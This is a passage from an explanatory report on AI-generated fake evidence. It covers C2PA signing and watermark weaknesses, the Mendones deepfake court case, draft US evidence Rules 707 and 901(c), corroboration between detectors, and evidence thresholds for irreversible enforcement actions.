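A valid signature does not prove that a photograph shows a real object. If a fraudster displays a generated picture of a smashed mug on a screen and photographs it with a genuine camera, the camera can correctly record that it took the picture at that time. The signature is valid even though there was no smashed mug. The standard allows a camera to add a depth map, which might reveal that the scene was flat, but most claims would still need an independent test, such as returning the mug.

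The value of a signature also depends on where the signing happened. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) have the most confidence in records that a company signs on its own well-protected servers. The owner of an ordinary computer can usually alter any program on it, including the one that writes the record's assertions, and so get a valid signature on false statements. Phones are easier to protect because Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has removed the built-in restrictions.

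Even an accurate record may be lost before the picture reaches the shop. Screenshots don't preserve it, and most upload systems remove it. The engineer Goedecke notes on his blog that sending a picture as a Facebook message and downloading it again is enough to lose the record. According to C2PA's security guidance, the standard does not protect against complete removal of the record.

A checker can sometimes use a watermark to recover a lost record. The signer hides an identification number in the pixels and keeps a copy of the record in a database, where the checker can look it up by that number. But if a website has recompressed the picture, the picture's hash no longer matches the stored one, and the checker can't tell from the hash whether anyone also changed what the picture shows. Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from a signed record,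 a watermark and a fingerprint (a code that stays similar after small edits). Only 20 of these gave high confidence, and all 20 required an exact match between hashes.

Someone who steals a signing key can sign anything, and the signatures will pass the mathematical test. The authority that issued the certificate can revoke it, but this works only if somebody notices the theft and whoever checks the signature looks for revocations. Ideally, photographs signed before the theft would stay valid, but telling them apart from the thief's requires a time stamp that nobody can alter.

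### The Nikon case

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025. The feature was officially still in beta, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025). The photographer Adam Horshack soon found a flaw that let the camera sign image data from another camera that had no certificate. Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. Horshack later got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

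Nikon then e-mailed its registered customers that it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued. In the e-mail, quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon said that the credentials on their images "are no longer valid and cannot be used as proof of provenance". The camera had signed something false without anyone stealing a key or breaking the cryptography. Photographers who had used the camera honestly also lost their proof.

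Invalidating the certificates did not immediately stop checkers from accepting the pictures, because the available checkers did not look for revocations by default. Horshack's pictures failed when he switched that check on. Cameras that already had a certificate could also keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service.

The problem lasted for months. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) report in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that the camera's certificate was revoked in November 2025. When they later checked an AI image that Horshack's camera had signed, Adobe's tool showed the signature as valid and another certified checker showed it as invalid, but neither mentioned the revocation. C2PA had made the revocation check optional to protect users' privacy.

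Golaszewski and colleagues, whose team included a researcher from the US National Security Agency, found other weaknesses in the standard:

- An attacker could replace a photograph's time stamp without detection, so a checker might display the wrong date.
- Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the GPS location outside the signed part of the file so that users could remove it for privacy. The researchers inserted a false location, and a certified checker displayed it.
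- A signed image from an Arizona government pilot passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Expired certificates were part of the cause of such failures.

They conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for legal evidence, journalism or financial disclosures. That seems right when a signature is the only proof offered. But most of these faults are in how the standard uses signatures, and better rules could fix them. Version 2.3, from January 2026, and the Pixel 10 Pro include some of the changes the team suggested, though version 2.4, from April, addressed none of the team's remaining concerns. According to C2PA, a trusted time stamp can also keep a record valid after its certificate expires, if someone adds the stamp in time.

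### Watermarks as a statistical test

A watermark is a pattern that a generator hides in its output for a detector to find later. Unlike a C2PA record, it is part of the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot or an upload. However, the detector gives a probability, whereas a signature check either passes or fails.

A common text watermark uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves, "marked" and "unmarked", with a new division at every step. The generator slightly favours marked tokens. A human writer doesn't know the key, so about half of the tokens in human text should be marked by chance.

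Suppose a witness statement has 200 tokens and 130 of them are marked. Without a watermark, the expected number is 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.07. The z-score, the distance from the expected number in standard deviations, is

z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 = 4.24

Chance alone would produce 130 or more marked tokens in about one human text in 75,000. A platform that checked 10 million human-written texts of this length would wrongly flag about 130 of them. The calculation assumes the tokens are independent, so a form letter that repeats phrases needs a more cautious threshold.

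The test is much weaker on short or reworded text. If 13 of 20 tokens are marked, the proportion is still 65%, but z is only 1.34, and about 13% of human texts would score at least as high. If the witness rewords half of the original 200 tokens, and the new ones are marked only by chance, the expected number of marked tokens falls to 115 and z to 2.12. Young and colleagues describe all text watermarks as vulnerable to paraphrasing and less reliable on short passages.

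SynthID-Image, Google's watermark for pictures, uses two neural networks. One makes invisible changes to the pixels, and the other is trained to detect them. The detector has to distinguish a faint pattern from ordinary variation, so it can miss a watermark or report one that isn't there.

### Removal and forgery

Attackers can cause those errors deliberately. *SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's paper on the system, lists their two main goals as removing a watermark so that a synthetic picture passes as real, and forging one so that someone else's picture looks synthetic.

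Recent experiments have both defeated and forged watermarks. *MarkNull* (2026) reports that advanced attacks defeated SynthID-Image, although it tested only 20 pictures. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) found that adding a second watermark can make the original unreadable. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) reports copying watermarks onto new pictures using a single marked example. These results come from different systems, so they don't give one success rate for watermarks in general.

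Attackers can use a public watermark detector for trial and error, as they can any other detector. If the company that runs the detector keeps it private, a shop or a journalist can't check a picture without the company's help. C2PA signatures largely avoid this choice between public and private because anybody can check a signature with the public key, but only someone with the secret key can make one.

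An attacker can discredit a genuine photograph without forging anything. Young and colleagues describe somebody who uses an AI editing tool to make a trivial change to a real picture. The tool correctly records that AI modified the picture, but a crude checker then labels the whole picture as AI-generated. A better checker displays the original beside the edited area so people can see how little changed.

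### Generators that leave no mark

Anyone can download an open-weight generator and run a private copy, so no company controls whether that copy marks its output. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from such models to carry neither watermarks nor signed records. A fraudster therefore doesn't need to remove a watermark if a generator that doesn't add one produces a good enough picture.

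Adoption is also incomplete for real photographs. In May 2026, Canon (2026) announced a C2PA system for news organisations that supports two of its camera models, initially in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Phones such as the Pixel 10 will reach far more people, but many pictures sent to shops and insurers still come from older devices or have passed through a messaging service.

### The EU's marking duty

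Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, as far as is technically feasible, so that others can detect its origin. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and changed the timetable. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), a system placed on the market on or after 2 August 2026 must comply from that date, while one already on the market has until 2 December 2026. In October 2026, the duty therefore applies to new generators but not yet to most of those already in use.

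The Omnibus did not postpone the other duties in Article 50. The law firm Cobalt explains that a person or organisation that uses AI to create deepfakes or publishes AI-generated text on matters of public interest must disclose this. Synthetic items in circulation before 2 August don't need marks added. The European Commission adopted guidelines on 20 July, and there is also a voluntary code of practice on marking.

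The duty should make it easier to recognise synthetic items from people who aren't trying to hide anything. It will do less against fraud, because a law on generators doesn't stop users from removing marks. California's law, as Young and colleagues summarised it in January 2026, is meant to close some of the gaps. From January 2027, large platforms must preserve standard provenance data where feasible, and hosting sites may not knowingly offer generators that leave no durable mark. But the law requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", which Young and colleagues consider technically unachievable.

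### What a missing mark shows

A watermark can show that an item is synthetic, and a signature can support its authenticity, but a missing watermark or signature usually shows little. In the *Abductive Corroboration* test of OpenAI images, only 18% of fakes had a readable watermark. At that rate, if 5% of the photographs a shop receives are synthetic, finding no watermark would lower the probability that a photograph is synthetic from 5% to about 4.1%.

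The next table repeats this calculation for other levels of adoption. It assumes that no authentic photograph carries an AI watermark and no synthetic one carries a valid camera signature, so forged watermarks or signatures would change the figures.

| What the checker finds | Assumed adoption | Probability synthetic (5% beforehand) |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 18% of synthetic photographs have a readable one | 4.1% |
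| No watermark | 90% of synthetic photographs have a readable one | 0.5% |
| No signature | 2% of authentic photographs have one | 5.1% |
| No signature | 90% of authentic photographs have one | 34% |

The 0.5% would be misleading in a fraud case. Somebody who wants to deceive the shop will choose an unmarked generator or remove the mark, so a missing watermark is almost useless for judging their evidence.

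The presence of a watermark is much stronger evidence than its absence, but forgery weakens it. Suppose a detector finds the mark in 80% of synthetic statements and, by chance, in one human statement in 75,000. If 5% of statements are synthetic, a statement with a detected mark is more than 99.9% likely to be synthetic. If forgers put the mark on one human statement in 1,000, the probability falls to about 98%. It could be far lower when someone has a reason to discredit the person who made the statement.

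### Who is harmed if unsigned evidence is distrusted

Based on the 34% in the table, it could become reasonable to distrust unsigned photographs once most honest people sign theirs. But that figure is an average over everyone who sends an unsigned picture. A customer whose old phone can't sign would send one whether or not her mug was broken, so the missing signature isn't evidence either way. Treating her as a 34% risk would penalise her for owning an old phone. The shop can't take every customer's word about their phone either, because a fraudster could claim to own an old one.

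The harm is greater for people who record abuses by soldiers or police. They may have cheap devices or no internet connection, and they can't film the event again with a better camera. Young and colleagues expect viewers to become more sceptical of unsigned media as signed records spread, and give footage of human rights abuses as a case where investigators may have to rely on other evidence. Some witnesses may also remove a signed record because the time and place in it could identify them.

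Distrust of unsigned records would also help people accused of wrongdoing. An official who appears in a genuine unsigned video could dismiss it as AI-generated and point to the missing signature. This is one form of the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain by calling genuine evidence fake when fakes are known to exist.

A shop could avoid much of this harm by using signatures only in the customer's favour. It might pay a small claim immediately if the photograph has a valid camera signature, and handle unsigned claims as it did before, by asking for the mug back or for a video call. Investigators can likewise look for other recordings of the same event, or establish a chain of custody as courts traditionally have, by questioning the person who filmed it and tracing who has handled the file since.

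## How courts treat evidence that may be AI-generated

A court that doubts an exhibit has stronger tools than a shop or an insurer. It can make the parties answer questions under oath, and it can end the case of a party that lies. A California judge did both in 2025 in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*. Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* describes the case as possibly one of the first documented in which someone offered a deepfake as genuine evidence.

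### A fabricated witness

Ariel and Maridol Mendones represented themselves in a housing dispute. In March 2025 they asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and filed videos, photographs and messages in support. Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that nine of the exhibits were AI-generated or altered, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025).

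Two of the videos appeared to show a witness named Geri Haas. Her face barely moved, and the footage repeated itself. Kolakowski could compare them with another exhibit that seemed to be a genuine recording of Haas. The accent, pauses, gestures and word choice all differed, and in the suspect videos the mouth didn't match the speech. JD Supra's *Objection SustAIned* reports that the plaintiffs had made their fake from authentic footage of Haas.

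Other exhibits had cruder faults. A picture supposedly from a Ring doorbell camera showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background. The plaintiffs said two screenshots of messages came from Instagram and Zoom, but both seemed to show the same app. At a hearing in June, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the exhibits were dead or unreachable. This made the judge more suspicious and ruled out the simplest independent test, which was to ask those witnesses.

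In July, Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to answer a list of questions under oath and to explain why she should not end their case. Michael Berman, who quotes much of her final ruling on the website of the legal organisation EDRM, writes that Maridol Mendones acknowledged that the videos involved AI but said that Haas had supplied the testimony. According to the metadata, an iPhone 6 Plus running iOS 12.5.5 had recorded one of them. Kolakowski rejected the explanation because Apple's own AI features need iOS 18 and a much newer phone.

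Kolakowski's argument from the age of the phone is weaker than the rest of her reasoning. An old phone can film or store a video made with another company's generator, and metadata can be false. Kolakowski suspected that someone had added metadata to the files later, because it included unusual entries such as a copyright claim. Berman compares the case with *Rossbach v. Montefiore Medical Center*, in which a forensic expert showed that the plaintiff's iPhone 5 could not have displayed an emoji in a text message she claimed to have received on it. The emoji contradicted the plaintiff's whole account of the message, but the age of the Mendones phone excluded only one company's AI. The comparison with the genuine recording of Haas was much better evidence of fabrication.

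Kolakowski remained suspicious of four other submissions, but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to investigate them. She therefore thought it would be ineffective to exclude only the exhibits she knew to be fake, since others might go unnoticed by her or the defendants. She also decided against a fine. She thought that referring the plaintiffs to prosecutors would be too severe and would do too little to repair the harm. On 9 September she dismissed the case with prejudice, which means that the plaintiffs can't bring it again. They had contested her provisional ruling but did not attend the hearing.

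None of the findings Berman quotes relies on a detector. The fakes were poor, and the judge had what appeared to be a genuine recording of the same person. A more polished video of a witness the court had never seen would have been much harder to expose this way.

### Acknowledged AI output and draft Rule 707

Kolakowski had to decide whether exhibits were fabricated. When a party openly offers the output of an AI system, the court must instead decide whether to trust it. The US Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted Rule 707 for acknowledged AI output and Rule 901(c) for suspected fabrication, but neither is in force.

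Under the existing Rule 702, a party that offers an expert's opinion must show that the opinion is more likely than not reliable, including when the expert relies on AI. But a party might instead call an employee who ran a facial-recognition program and can report the match without knowing how the program works. It isn't clear that Rule 702 covers this testimony. The party could also offer the output directly, with a certificate that it came from the program. The certificate establishes that the output is authentic, but not that it is reliable.

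Draft Rule 707 would close this gap. Under the May 2026 text in Furman's report, AI output offered without an expert must meet the same four conditions as an expert's opinion. It must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The party offering it must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system produced it, but in exceptional circumstances the judge may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side must also get reasonable notice.

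The committee's draft note lists what a judge should consider, including whether the training data represents the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output, although an expert may be able to justify admitting it with studies that show a low error rate.

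These conditions would be hard for a detector of synthetic images to meet. The draft defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so the definition would probably cover a detector's score. A party that offered the score without an expert would then need evidence of the detector's accuracy on files like the disputed one. Good results on clean pictures would not be enough for a video that several people had forwarded and compressed.

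The committee published an earlier version in August 2025 and received 59 written comments. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, so the revised text refers to "artificial intelligence" instead. Some feared the rule would encourage parties to offer AI output without an expert. The committee considered requiring an expert in every case, but preferred to allow exceptions because future validation methods might make an expert unnecessary.

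The Justice Department opposes adopting Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that judges can already require an expert and that the problem has yet to appear in court. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, disagreed. She said that software that only copies a phone's contents may not need an expert, but that defenders already see cases in which AI does analysis an expert would normally do, such as inferring relationships from the messages. The law professor Andrea Roth added that a judge can currently admit such an analysis through a lay witness without any Rule 702 scrutiny. Her concern remains even if few disputes have arisen, because a defendant who never learns how the software works may not discover its errors.

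### Suspected fabrication and draft Rule 901(c)

The existing test of authenticity is easy to pass. Under Rule 901(a), the party offering an item needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is genuine, and the jury then decides whether it is. Testimony from a witness who recognises the people in a video can be enough. But a good deepfake also shows recognisable people, so this testimony does little to establish that the recorded event took place.

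Draft Rule 901(c) has two steps. The party challenging an item must first present evidence sufficient to support a finding that generative AI fabricated all or part of it. If the challenger does so, the party offering the item must show the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. (One sentence in Furman's report assigns this second burden to the challenger, but the text of the draft and its note assign it to the party offering the item.)

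Suppose an employee sues her company and offers a voicemail in which her manager appears to threaten her. The manager could not start an inquiry just by pointing out that AI can clone voices. He might succeed with phone records showing he made no call that day. The employee would then need more than a colleague who recognises his voice. She might produce the phone that received the message, or the phone company's copy. If the judge admitted the voicemail, the manager could still argue to the jury that it was fake.

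Courts already differ on such disputes. The committee's reporter, who prepares its drafts, described a New York appeal in which the majority excluded a video as a deepfake that nobody had adequately authenticated. The dissent objected that this would make parties prove in every case that their videos were not deepfakes. In a federal case in Virginia, the judge accepted a witness's testimony as sufficient despite a credible challenge. The reporter said the draft would change both results.

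The hardest part of the draft is the threshold for the challenger. Shapiro asked how anyone could meet it if the best fakes are undetectable. The reporter replied that there may be signs outside the content, such as the device on which the item originated. Furman suggested the opposite problem, that a defendant might meet the threshold fairly easily by swearing that he is not the person in the video. Guilty defendants could then routinely force prosecutors to meet the higher standard. But an innocent person framed with a good fake may have nothing to offer except a sworn denial. The draft leaves judges to decide how much weight to give a denial.

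Some committee members doubted that a new rule was necessary, because judges have long dealt with forgeries and presenting fabricated evidence is already a crime. Furman answered that deepfakes are easier to make than older forgeries and harder to detect, and that a recording can influence a jury far more than a document. But his answer doesn't explain why the stricter test should apply only to generative AI. A challenger may be able to prove a recording is false without knowing what software produced it. The committee considered covering every kind of forgery, which would avoid this problem, but its reporter warned that this would unsettle established law, for example on social media posts.

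### Why the committee is waiting

The committee has kept Rule 901(c) in draft because it has found few cases that would need it. The Federal Judicial Center surveyed all federal trial judges, and 931 (45%) replied. Only 15 had encountered a deepfake challenge. Among the others, 82% said they would require some initial showing before considering such a challenge, and a narrow majority wanted the rules to address deepfakes.

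However, the survey counts only disputes, so it does not include fakes that nobody challenges. One reply described a defendant who pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for fabricating audio or video evidence that had led to another person's indictment. The deepfake issue came up only at his sentencing, and the court did not rule on it. The survey also left out state courts, where *Mendones* was heard and where Furman expects deepfakes to appear more often, for instance in family cases.

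The figure of 15 is therefore good evidence that federal judges rarely have to rule on deepfakes, but it doesn't reliably show how many they see. Undetected fakes are still a weak argument for this rule, because the rule would apply only after someone had challenged an item and found evidence against it. Courts would need other measures, such as better access to forensic examiners, to find fakes that nobody suspects.

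Waiting has a drawback because federal rules take years to change. Even if the committee had published Rule 901(c) for comment in summer 2026, the rule could not have taken effect before December 2028. In May the committee instead accepted another year's delay and planned a small conference for its autumn meeting, where AI specialists and trial lawyers would discuss both drafts. It wants a finished text of Rule 901(c) ready in case deepfake disputes become common.

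### The liar's dividend in court

The threshold in Rule 901(c) partly guards against the liar's dividend, in which someone avoids the consequences of genuine evidence by calling it fake. Making a bare allegation takes almost no effort, but answering it may require the original file, a forensic examiner and weeks of delay.

Lawyers were suggesting that evidence could be fake before current AI generators existed. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), the defence wanted to show the jury how easily anyone can fake a text message. The trial judge refused, and the appeal court agreed, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a lawyer told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were manufactured, and the court overturned the judgment his side had won. Furman's committee cites both cases as evidence that judges can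 already stop lawyers from suggesting that no recording can be trusted.

A defendant who disputes one particular recording is harder to deal with. The committee discussed a case in which a man claimed that a video of him committing a sexual assault was a deepfake. The court admitted the video and treated his claim as relevant only to how much weight the video deserved. This approach kept an unsupported claim from excluding the evidence, but it would also leave a jury to assess a well-supported claim without the judge first deciding whether the video was authentic.

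The problem could be more serious at the International Criminal Court (ICC), because evidence of war crimes often consists of videos that strangers filmed and reposted. The court's 2017 arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, for example, drew on social media videos of alleged executions. No ICC chamber has yet ruled on a fully developed claim that such footage is synthetic, according to *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026). The paper, by a scholar at the University of Tehran, proposes how the court should handle such a claim.

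Dashti proposes that the party offering a video first explain where it came from and how investigators preserved it, in as much detail as the video's importance requires. A challenger who wants closer scrutiny would then have to give a concrete reason, such as unexplained editing or several inconsistent versions. If the reason is good enough, the judges would choose a proportionate response, such as ordering the prosecution to disclose the original file, appointing an expert or giving the video less weight. They would exclude the video only in exceptional cases.

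The Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, forbids reversing the burden of proof or making the accused rebut the evidence, which complicates placing any duty on the accused. Dashti argues that his threshold is compatible with this because the accused must only give a reason for closer scrutiny, not prove anything. A defendant who gives no adequate reason can still argue that the video deserves little weight, and the prosecution must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Dashti also points out that the court already requires defendants to give notice of an alibi, but concedes that the comparison is limited because an alibi is a defence, not an objection to evidence.

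Dashti's threshold is lower than the one in Rule 901(c), which requires actual evidence of fabrication, and he would lower it further when the prosecution controls the material. His threshold seems right for a defendant who has never had access to the original file, but it may be too easy to exploit. He accepts a missing original as a possible reason for closer scrutiny, and much genuine footage from war zones reaches investigators only after people have reposted it and the original has disappeared. The judges would have to prevent this common problem from triggering an expensive inquiry every time, perhaps by asking whether other evidence already confirms the video.

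### Corroboration

Scots criminal law requires that kind of confirmation. According to *Raitt on Evidence*, a textbook quoted in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, one witness's testimony can't prove a crucial fact unless evidence from a second, independent source supports it.

The study applies a similar idea to detectors, accepting a verdict only when several agree. It tested three openly available detectors on 4,000 images, half generated by OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and half authentic. For 400 of those images, it added a commercial detector and OpenAI's watermark check, making five methods in total. The table shows how the results changed as more methods had to agree.

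| Flags required | Synthetic images caught (3 detectors) | Authentic images wrongly flagged (3 detectors) | Synthetic images caught (5 methods) | Authentic images wrongly flagged (5 methods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 95.7% | 20.7% | 98.0% | 28.0% |
| At least two | 69.5% | 1.7% | 91.5% | 2.0% |
| At least three | 6.5% | 0% | 69.0% | 0% |

Requiring two methods to flag an item removed over 90% of the false positives in both tests. This rule missed few additional fakes with five methods but many with three, because one of the three caught hardly any fakes at its usual threshold. A single detector with a stricter threshold would also produce fewer false positives, and the study did not test whether requiring agreement works better than using a stricter threshold.

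The detectors were not fully independent either. If the three detectors' errors had been unrelated, at least two would have wrongly flagged the same photograph about 19 times in 2,000, but they did so 33 times. At those error rates, if 5% of disputed images were synthetic, about 69% of the images that two detectors flagged would be. That might satisfy a civil court that fabrication was more likely than not, but would be far too uncertain for a criminal conviction.

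Agreement between detectors is also a poor equivalent of the Scottish requirement because most detectors examine the same pixels. A second source in the ordinary legal sense would be a bystander's separate recording, a witness who was present, or a satellite image of the same street. Two copies of one video on different websites don't qualify, and neither does a chain of custody, the documented history of who has held a file. Dashti notes that a chain of custody can show that a video hasn't changed since investigators collected it, but not that it was genuine when somebody first uploaded it.

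A strict rule requiring corroboration would exclude true evidence when the victim is the only witness to a crime and a single phone holds the only recording of it. Separate evidence can also confirm a video's place or date without confirming the disputed part, such as one person's face.

### How much a detector's score should count

A detector's score is most useful to a court as a reason to investigate. Dashti would let a challenger rely on a credible alert about a particular face or section of audio, but not on an unexplained screenshot of a score. Rule 901(c) doesn't specify whether a score would meet its threshold. If judges accepted scores too readily, a false positive would force an honest party to prove that a genuine recording was authentic, which may be impossible if the original is gone.

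Dashti argues that judges should not give a detector's score any weight until they know which file the detector examined, which version of the software produced the score and what threshold it used. They should also know the detector's error rates on comparable material and whether someone else can reproduce the result. Even then, he would not treat the score as the probability that the item is fake, or a pass as proof that it is genuine.

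In *Mendones*, a high score for the video of Geri Haas would have given the judge a good reason to compare it with the genuine recording. The comparison would still have been the better evidence, because the plaintiffs could see each difference for themselves and try to explain it.

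## What makes a security or enforcement action irreversible

The judge in *Mendones* had months to compare videos and question the parties before she ended the case. A platform closing an account or a police officer making an arrest may act within minutes on untested evidence. The harm from a mistake then depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action.

### Three tests

How reversible an action is depends on whether anyone can restore the earlier state, how long that would take, and whether money can compensate the person for what they lost in the meantime. An action is irreversible if a mistake leaves harm that neither restoration nor money can fully repair. The next table applies these tests to six actions, ordered roughly from most to least reversible.

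| Action | Restoring the earlier state | Time needed | What money can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment hold | Release the money | Minutes to days | Usually everything, unless the person needed the money at once |
| Account closure | Reopen the account, if the platform kept its contents | Days to months | Lost sales, but not always lost customers or contacts |
| Deletion of data | Possible only from a backup | Hours, or never | The cost of recreating the data, where that is possible |
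| Arrest | Release the person | Hours to months | Lost wages, but not time in custody or distress |
| Deportation | Bring the person back, if both countries allow it | Months to years, or never | Travel and lost income, but not separation from family or violence after arrival |
| Lethal force | Impossible | Never | Nothing for the person killed |

This order won't fit every case. Deleting the only copy of a family's photographs can do more lasting harm than an arrest that ends within an hour, while deleting a file with a good backup may do none.

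Reversing an action does not always undo its effects. Suppose a benefits agency stops a tenant's housing support because a detector flags her rental contract as fake. She falls behind with the rent and her landlord evicts her. Three months later, the agency accepts that the contract is genuine, restores the benefit and pays all the missed instalments, but another family now lives in the flat. The tests therefore have to cover everything the action is likely to cause, including what other people do in response.

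Compensation also helps only if somebody has to pay it. The Institute for Justice, a US group, campaigns against immunity doctrines, which shield officials from lawsuits, because they can leave people without redress when officials violate their rights. It supported the case of David Sosa, whom officers in Martin County, Florida, arrested twice because they mistook him for someone else.

### How certain to be before acting

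Suppose a platform suspects that a seller is using fabricated receipts. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is correct, W the cost of closing an honest seller's account, and M the cost of leaving a fraudster's account open. Closing the account costs (1 − p) × W on average, and leaving it open costs p × M. Closure is the cheaper choice only if

p > W / (W + M)

If W is 900 and M is 100, the threshold is 900 / 1,000, or 90%. If a payment hold would cost an honest seller 20, W falls to 20 and the threshold to 20 / 120, or about 17%. The same evidence can therefore justify a hold but not a closure.

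A single flag rarely justifies an action with a 90% threshold. If 5% of receipts are synthetic, a flag from the detector in the refund example, which has a likelihood ratio of 90, raises the probability that a receipt is synthetic to about 83%. Reaching 90% would take a likelihood ratio of 171. Even that would not establish that the seller had committed fraud.

The formula gives a sound threshold only if the costs in it are accurate, and the organisation that chooses them may not bear them. The platform loses money when it misses a fraudster, but the honest seller suffers most of the harm from a wrongful closure. If the platform counts only 25 of the 900 in harm from a wrongful closure, its threshold falls from 90% to 20%, and it will close many honest sellers' accounts while appearing to follow the rule.

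### The value of waiting

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but the platform may also be able to wait and learn more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analyzes the value of this option in decisions such as whether to develop wild land. Preserving the land has extra value if people may later learn how much it is worth, because they can still develop it then but can't undo development.

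Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. A planner who replaces every uncertain future value with its average, and treats that average as certain, will choose irreversible options too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk.

The same reasoning applies to the suspected seller. If the platform is 92% sure of fraud, the formula favours closure, because closing the account costs 72 on average (8% × 900), compared with 92 for leaving it open (92% × 100). But suppose the seller's bank can settle the question in two days, during which a fraudster would steal another 10. Waiting for the bank costs 9.2 on average (92% × 10), so the platform should wait, even though its confidence is above the 90% threshold.

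Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, derived the rule that a business should make an irreversible investment only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Closing the account at once would be better for the platform only if a fraudster could steal more than about 78 during the two days.

Waiting has no value if the action is fully reversible. A platform that could reopen an account without loss to the seller could close it now and correct a mistake later. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* makes the corresponding point about business, that uncertainty does not affect the timing of a reversible investment. Waiting also has no value if no new information will arrive, or if none of it could change the decision. Leaving a claim unread in a queue for two days helps nobody. Whether a human reviewer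 would use the time well is a separate question.

These results are clearest for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to close an account. The case for extra caution is less general for choices of degree, such as how much of a seller's income to hold. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this case holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails under some assumptions about how people trade present benefits against future ones.

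### When doing nothing is also irreversible

The strongest objection to waiting is that inaction can also do permanent harm. An intruder in a company's network may be copying customer records, which the company can't recall once they have left. Each minute of delay may let the intruder take more. If a missed intrusion costs 9,000 and a mistaken response costs 900, the probability of an intrusion needed to justify a response falls to about 9%.

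This objection is correct, but it supports a fast response, not necessarily a drastic one. The security team can disconnect a suspect computer within minutes and reconnect it if the alarm was false. Wiping the computer would also stop the intruder, but it might destroy the evidence of what happened.

Police have less room for compromise when the gunman is real. If shooting an innocent person and failing to stop a killer would each result in one death, the threshold for shooting is a 50% probability that the person is about to kill. If the gunman would kill three people, the threshold is 25%. These figures are uncomfortably low, and they would be dangerous if police applied them to an anonymous call or a video. Such a report can justify sending armed officers and clearing a building, but the officers can see much more when they arrive. The decision to use lethal force should depend on how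 likely it is that the person in front of them is about to kill and that nothing less would prevent it. Sometimes an officer has only a second to decide whether a dark object is a gun. There may be no interim measure available then, and either mistake can be fatal.

Lower evidence thresholds for emergencies also give people who fabricate evidence a reason to invent an emergency. LaGrone's *AI-generated fake evidence is landing people in jail* describes a woman in St Petersburg, Florida, who used AI to create a photograph of a man she said had burgled her home and raped her. She later admitted to police that she had lied. An accusation this serious can create pressure to act on weaker evidence because delay seems dangerous. Police therefore need to examine the evidence of urgency as well as the evidence of guilt, because both may come from the same fabricated item.

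### The halted trains

An interim measure can protect against both mistakes if it prevents most of the harm from a real threat and does little harm when the threat is false. For example, after a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire in December 2025, a picture that appeared to show major damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025). The bridge was undamaged, but the stoppage delayed 32 passenger and freight services.

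Nobody has publicly established who made the picture or how. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Photo of Damaged Bridge Temporarily Halts Rail Services* (2025) attributes it to a prankster using AI. But two weeks after the earthquake, the law firm CMS wrote in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) that the picture's precise origin was still unverified and that AI was only suspected.

Network Rail could stop the trains before settling that question. The rail minister Hendy (2025) explained in *Railways*, a written answer to Parliament, that it treated the picture like an unconfirmed phone call from a member of the public. Its procedure is to warn or stop trains while checking the report against drivers' accounts, CCTV and sensors on the structure, and to send staff to inspect, which in this case served as the independent test.

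Stopping the trains was reasonable even if the picture was very likely fake. If a train on a collapsed bridge would be 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary halt, a halt is justified once the probability of a collapse exceeds about 0.1%. Genuine bridge faults occur in the region. BBC's *Workington to Carlisle trains cancelled for bridge repairs* describes one that closed a line for more than a week.

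The halt still did some irreversible harm, because passengers could not recover the evening they lost. The OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025), an entry in its register of AI incidents, therefore classes the harm as realised rather than potential. Network Rail complained of a cost to taxpayers and extra work for its staff. CMS asks who should pay, but reports finding no formal investigation.

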